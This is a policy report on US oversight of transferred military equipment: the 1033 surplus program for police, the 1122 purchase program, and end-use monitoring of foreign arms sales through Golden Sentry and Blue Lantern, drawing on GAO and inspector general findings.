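| Is the quantity right? | One warehouse handed over 51 infrared illuminators instead of 48 | GAO called for a check before items leave |

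The revised form required applicants to attest that they represented a legitimate law enforcement agency. GAO's investigators had already invented a statute, so this requirement would not have stopped them. Visiting applicants is a much better check. DLA also wrote agreements for federal agencies, which had previously joined without written terms like those for local police. By April 2017, seven of the 25 participating federal agencies had signed. The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to assess the program's exposure to fraud.

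GAO tested only the route for federal agencies. A fictitious town police department would also have needed approval from the governor's coordinator, who would be more likely to notice that it did not exist. But federal agencies received about a third of the controlled items transferred from 2013 through 2015. They also took ownership of the equipment, so DLA did not inspect it afterward. Five of the 13 federal agencies that replied to a GAO survey either did not track the controlled equipment their field offices had obtained or did not know whether they did.

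### What the records could not show about crime

The program's records also affected the debate over whether to keep the safeguards. When the Trump administration lifted the bans in 2017, the Justice Department justified the decision partly by citing two economics papers that had found surplus military equipment reduces crime. Both papers used records the government had released in 2014.

Two studies in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* later found serious problems with those records. Gunderson and colleagues' *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (2021) compared them with more detailed audit data. It concluded that the 2014 data were flawed and that the newer data provided no evidence of a reduction in crime.

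In the other study, *Police demilitarization and violent crime* (2021), Kenneth Lowande examined 3.8 million archived inventory records. He found that most of the variation in militarization came from sources earlier researchers had not observed, which made their findings about crime unreliable. The University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020) adds that the same problems affect studies that found military equipment makes police more violent.

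Lowande also used the recall after the 2015 order to study what happened when police lost equipment. He found little evidence of an effect on violent crime or officers' safety. That makes it harder to defend the 2017 decision as a way to protect the public, but the result applies mainly to the kinds of equipment DLA recalled, and police kept their rifles and mine-resistant trucks.

An inventory that helps DLA find a rifle may be of little use to a researcher. DLA's public list covers a single point in time, and ordinary equipment is dropped from it once the police department becomes the owner. Someone comparing two years' lists could mistake a change of ownership for a loss of equipment. LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020) reports that Tom Clark, one of Gunderson's co-authors, argued that governments trying out a policy should require enough reporting for analysts to study whether it works.

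### Police ownership of small arms

In April 2025, Trump ordered federal officials to increase the supply of surplus military equipment to local police. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) proposed seven policy changes. It has since given police priority over other civilian programs and let them take ownership of most ordinary vehicles and other commercially available equipment immediately instead of after a year.

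A third change is that some police agencies now own small arms they previously had on loan. *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026), an article in DLA's own magazine, reports that in Michigan, the Alpena County sheriff's office became the owner of two in March and the Clawson police became the owners of 17 in April. Michigan is a test for a wider rollout, and police departments across the country have about 40,000 small arms from the program.

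Michigan's coordinator, Larry Goerge, said departments could now treat these weapons like ones they had bought. They no longer have to report to the program if they modify a weapon or if one is damaged.

DLA still states on its website that controlled property "always remains" on its books because it belongs to the Pentagon. This is still the general rule, but it is no longer true of every weapon. The 19 weapons in Alpena and Clawson are fewer than one in 2,000 of the small arms on loan, and the new policy does not cover armored vehicles or night-vision equipment. *36 states attend LESO seminar in Battle Creek* (Joy, 2026) reports that DLA's disposal branch told state coordinators at the May seminar that accountability for controlled property was still its highest priority, and listed the transfers of small arms among its recent improvements. The two statements are compatible if DLA continues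 to count what it owns carefully while owning fewer weapons.

There are sensible arguments for the change. Many departments already have rifles they bought themselves and don't report to the Pentagon. Following two sets of rules for similar weapons in the same armory creates extra work. State law and department policies still apply, as do federal registration rules for some weapons.

But ownership also let DLA take weapons back. It could recall 1,623 bayonets because they still belonged to the Pentagon. If DLA gave rifles away outright and a future president decided that police should not have a certain kind, DLA could not simply recall them. It would also lose a reason to inspect the weapons it had given away, and it could no longer repossess weapons from a department that kept losing them.

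Congress had not required the Pentagon to keep ownership. The statute allows it to "transfer" small arms, and the section's title refers to "sale or donation". DLA could therefore end the loans without a vote in Congress, but the statute still requires the annual certifications and the public website. The website must list all controlled property transferred, and the law defines controlled property by its code, regardless of who owns it. On a plain reading, DLA should continue to list the rifles it has given away, but whether it will is unclear.

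### Equipment from other sources

One objection to focusing on the 1033 program is that most military-style equipment reaches police by other routes. Departments can buy it with federal grants, money from seized property or their own budgets. The Policing Project found that the eight agencies it visited preferred these other sources, and concluded that ending the 1033 program would not stop police from acquiring militarized equipment. Eight agencies are too few to establish what share of equipment comes from each source, but they show that police would still have several other ways to get it if free equipment were banned.

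The 1122 program, which dates from 1994, lets state and local police buy new equipment through the federal government for drug enforcement, homeland security and emergencies. The Intercept's *An Obscure Military Program Helps Local Cops Buy Armored Cars and Spyware* (2025) reports that the average discount is about 20%. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency found records of $127 million in purchases, including 16 BearCat armored vehicles, a $1.5 million license for surveillance software and many ordinary police cars and radios.

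The group's co-founder guesses that the true total is above $500 million, because few agencies answered the group's requests for records. That is still far less than the 1033 program's billions, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts recent purchases and the other counts the original price of old equipment. The 1122 purchases alone therefore don't show that most equipment comes from outside the 1033 program, and there is no central public record of them that could settle the question.

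The 2015 executive order applied to every federal program that gave police equipment or money to buy it. The statutory bans in the 2021 defense act have lasted longer than the order did, but they apply only to transfers under the 1033 program.

The 1122 program has far fewer safeguards after a sale. The police department owns almost everything it buys, and a 2014 White House review concluded that "there is no compliance to monitor". The program's Texas coordinator told Women for Weapons Trade Transparency that his office does not count or audit the equipment once it arrives. The federal government also does not check whether police use it for the permitted purposes.

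Weapons that police buy through the 1122 program are the exception, because the Army tracks them and police must eventually return them. The group could not establish how, or whether, the Army enforces this. On paper, a department now has less freedom to keep a rifle it buys through the program than the Clawson police have to keep the rifles they got for free.

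## Weapons sold abroad under end-use conditions

A foreign government that buys American weapons owns them, unlike a police department with a borrowed rifle. But it accepts limits, called end-use conditions, that last until it uses the weapons up or disposes of them. The United States has supplied more than 100 foreign partners, and its transfers of arms and military services reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025).

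American inspectors mainly check whether buyers still have the most sensitive weapons and store them securely. They are much less able to find out how buyers use the weapons. When GAO examined how the State Department handled possible violations, the department could document its decision on whether to tell Congress about three incidents but could not do so for more than 150 others.

### What a buyer agrees to

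The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) oversees arms sales for the Pentagon. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of its manual, lists what a foreign government promises:

- to use the weapons only for their intended purpose;
- not to give them to anyone outside its own government without written American consent;
- to protect them about as well as the United States would;
- to let American officials observe how it uses them, and to answer their questions.

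If an agreement does not define the permitted purposes, US law does. The purposes listed in the law include internal security and legitimate self-defense, which are broad enough to cover most of what armies do.

The consent rule, which officials call third-party transfer, covers more than resale. A country needs permission to donate old American vehicles to a neighbor, and it can break the rule by sending equipment to a repair shop the United States has not approved.

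The main penalty is a ban on further supplies, which applies if the president or Congress finds a "substantial" violation, judged by the quantity of weapons or the gravity of the consequences. The president can keep sales going by certifying that a cutoff would seriously harm US security, although Congress can override that with a joint resolution. Otherwise the ban lasts until the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts the country's assurances that it won't happen again.

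### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

The Pentagon's monitoring program, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. Blue Lantern covers sales by American companies under a State Department license. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the State Department office that writes policy on these exports also runs Blue Lantern.

| | Golden Sentry, routine | Golden Sentry, enhanced | Blue Lantern |
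|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Everything in government-to-government transfers | Sensitive technology and weapons that would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands | Selected commercial exports |
| When | At least once a quarter in each country | Every year | Before licensing, before shipment or after delivery |
| What inspectors check | Whatever they can see on visits they make for other reasons | Serial numbers and storage security | Whether the foreign parties are genuine, the goods arrived and the buyer is keeping its promises |

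Military staff at US embassies do most of the Golden Sentry work. Routine monitoring requires only one look at one American item per quarter. Such a visit can still be useful. GAO describes an official who noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the buyer had passed them to a unit the United States had not approved.

Enhanced monitoring is much stricter. American specialists normally have to certify a storage site before the weapons arrive. Each year, embassy staff check the weapons' serial numbers against a database and inspect the site. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, looked for tampering with the missile. DSCA's *Golden Sentry Enhanced End-Use Monitoring Checklist*, an older document, also tells inspectors to look for unusually light containers and to review the buyer's records of its two-person counts.

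Blue Lantern can stop a suspicious sale before anything leaves the country. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the State Department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025. The department closed over 350 cases, 27% of them with an unfavorable result. The reasons included refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases, and failure to confirm that the foreign party existed, in nine. A similar check would have exposed the fake police agency that GAO created to get surplus equipment.

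The State Department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks, so the 27% figure is probably higher than the share of all commercial arms exports that have problems.

### Checking where weapons are

Location checks have failed even with a close ally. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the United States sent Israel $13.4 billion in military aid, and the Pentagon's inspector general later audited how the aid was monitored. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that by November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war. Officials also could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into combat. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

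The inspector general had found a similar problem in Ukraine. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) reported that, as of June 2, 2023, inventories were overdue for 59% of the equipment that required them, measured by value ($1.005 billion of $1.699 billion). Monitoring had nonetheless improved since Russia's full-scale invasion. In 2022, DSCA began letting countries in hostile environments count their own weapons and report the results, because American officials could not safely visit many sites.

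An overdue inventory does not mean anyone has stolen or sold the weapons. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American aid to Ukraine, reports that the US military had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse there by mid-2026. However, the military doesn't count battlefield capture as illicit diversion, so the finding doesn't cover missiles that Russian troops seize. It also depends partly on Ukraine's own reports.

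These checks are possible because a missile can be in only one place. If a buyer gives one away, the next honest count will be one short, and the serial number can identify the missile if it turns up elsewhere. Once the buyer fires it, nobody can pass it on. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Buyers of complex weapons also depend on others for repairs, as Ukraine does for its Patriot air defense systems, but a downloaded model needs no spare parts.

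### Checking what weapons are used for

An inventory check can confirm that a rifle is in storage, but not how soldiers have used it. In 2022, GAO found that Golden Sentry, the Pentagon's monitoring program, was not designed to detect unauthorized uses. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether the program gives reasonable assurance that buyers use equipment only as intended. Two years later, Pentagon officials said they were working with the State Department on a study.

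In one case that GAO reviewed, DSCA told the State Department that a foreign partner might be using an American aircraft for unauthorized purposes. The department decided that this was not a violation, because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and told the embassy to clarify them. The condition was too vague to enforce even though DSCA had noticed the possible misuse. This was also one of the better-documented cases, since the department could provide records of its findings or actions for only two of the 12 incidents that GAO selected.

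Officials often have to learn about misuse from people outside the monitoring program. In 2023, the State Department introduced a separate process for reports that foreign forces may have harmed civilians with American weapons. GAO recommended a way for outside parties to submit allegations, such as an online form, but the department said it would be impractical to consider them. Witnesses, journalists and aid workers are often the first to know about an airstrike on civilians, so the process leaves out some of the best sources.

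### What happened to 158 possible violations

DSCA keeps a database of possible violations, including unauthorized transfers and poor security. As of February 2025, it listed 158 incidents, most reported since 2019. Embassy staff found many of these through their monitoring. Foreign governments reported 15 themselves, and 12 came from the news or social media. GAO found that the database omitted three incidents that other sources had reported directly to the State Department.

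The State Department is responsible for investigating, and its officials told GAO that they look into every incident they hear about. But they could not say how many they had reviewed, and the database doesn't settle it:

| Information on the State Department's investigation | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 20 | 62 | 82 |
| None | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

Of the 62 closed cases with some information, 30 had no clear finding. The database showed a clear result in 32 of the 105 closed cases, or fewer than a third.

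Some serious reports seem to have received little attention. In 2022, officials learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The database included the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible said he had not investigated the case. Another official did not remember a 2020 report that someone had transferred an American military vehicle to a terrorist organization, and that case was still open five years later.

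The law requires the State Department to tell Congress promptly about any substantial violation that "may have occurred", and immediately about any unauthorized transfer that did occur. The Intercept (2025) points out that these thresholds are low "by design". In practice, officials usually don't consider reporting a violation until they have confirmed it.

The department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and considered none of them substantial. One involved poor security. The other two, both in the same country, involved a hostile armed group operating American vehicles. The second of those two reports took 30 weeks. Officials could not confirm whether they had told Congress about five other apparently unauthorized transfers in the database.

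Many of the more than 150 incidents may have been minor, and some may not have been violations at all, so the total doesn't show that the department hid that many violations. But some entries suggested the loss of dozens of sensitive items, and the department had no records showing that it had considered whether Congress needed to know. Its officials had to search old emails to answer GAO's questions.

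GAO made six recommendations. It wants the State Department to:

- tell the Pentagon and embassies which incidents to report, and how soon;
- set required steps and deadlines for investigations;
- assign responsibility for them in its official manual, which names no office;
- record the status and findings of each investigation;
- share them with the Pentagon and embassy staff;
- establish how to decide whether to inform Congress, and document each decision.

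The department agreed with all six recommendations. In June 2026, nine months after the review, GAO still listed them all as open, with new guidance and procedures planned but not finished. The Pentagon, however, rejected a 2022 GAO recommendation to write policies for recording and tracking incidents, and later said its guidance already covered this.

### Deterrence and the seller's reluctance

Enhanced monitoring probably deters some diversion. A buyer knows that inspectors will look for particular serial numbers each year, and that a weapon held by another country without American consent is by itself strong evidence of a violation. The threat of losing supplies is also credible. In one case, the State Department confirmed an unauthorized transfer, paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. The size of the deterrent effect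 is unknown because nobody can count the transfers that governments considered and rejected.

The seller has diplomatic reasons not to find a violation. The United States supplies weapons to countries whose cooperation it wants, and a formal finding could force it to stop. The embassy staff who inspect the weapons also manage the sales and work with the buyer's officials. A Pentagon official told GAO that they might not report poorly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship. State Department officials said they might consider the effect on foreign relations when deciding whether a violation was substantial.

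It is hard to tell how much of the poor record comes from reluctance. State Department officials blamed competing duties, and an overworked office would leave many of the same gaps as a reluctant one. Some discretion is also sensible, since getting a buyer to replace the wrong kind of lock may do more good than reporting the problem to Washington.

But US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 foreign partners in GAO's sample while those incidents were under investigation. The United States was also considering giving more weapons to a country that may have tampered with a similar one in November 2023, although the investigation was still unfinished in February 2025. An unproven allegation should not automatically block a sale to an ally, but a government has less reason to fear an investigation if it expects its next order to go through anyway.

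The Trump administration wants to make arms sales faster. An executive order in February 2026, published as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to write clear criteria for enhanced monitoring. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), the order also seeks to make the consent process for retransfers more efficient, to reduce delays and "cumbersome bureaucracy". The Stimson Center, a think tank, concludes in *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* that these instructions mostly imply less regulation. It adds that the order gives officials a more active role in promoting sales, which could strengthen their reasons not to find violations.

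DSCA issued the new criteria on May 13 in *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), which presents them as strengthening the program. A general, admiral or senior civilian must now sign any military request to add a weapon to the list. A shorter list could let inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous items, which might help where staff are scarce, as in Israel. But the list is on a restricted Pentagon website, so the public can't see whether it has shrunk. The criteria cover critical military technology, built-in encryption, and portable weapons that terrorists could hide. They all concern the harm if a weapon or its secrets reach someone other than the buyer, not what the buyer might do with the weapon.
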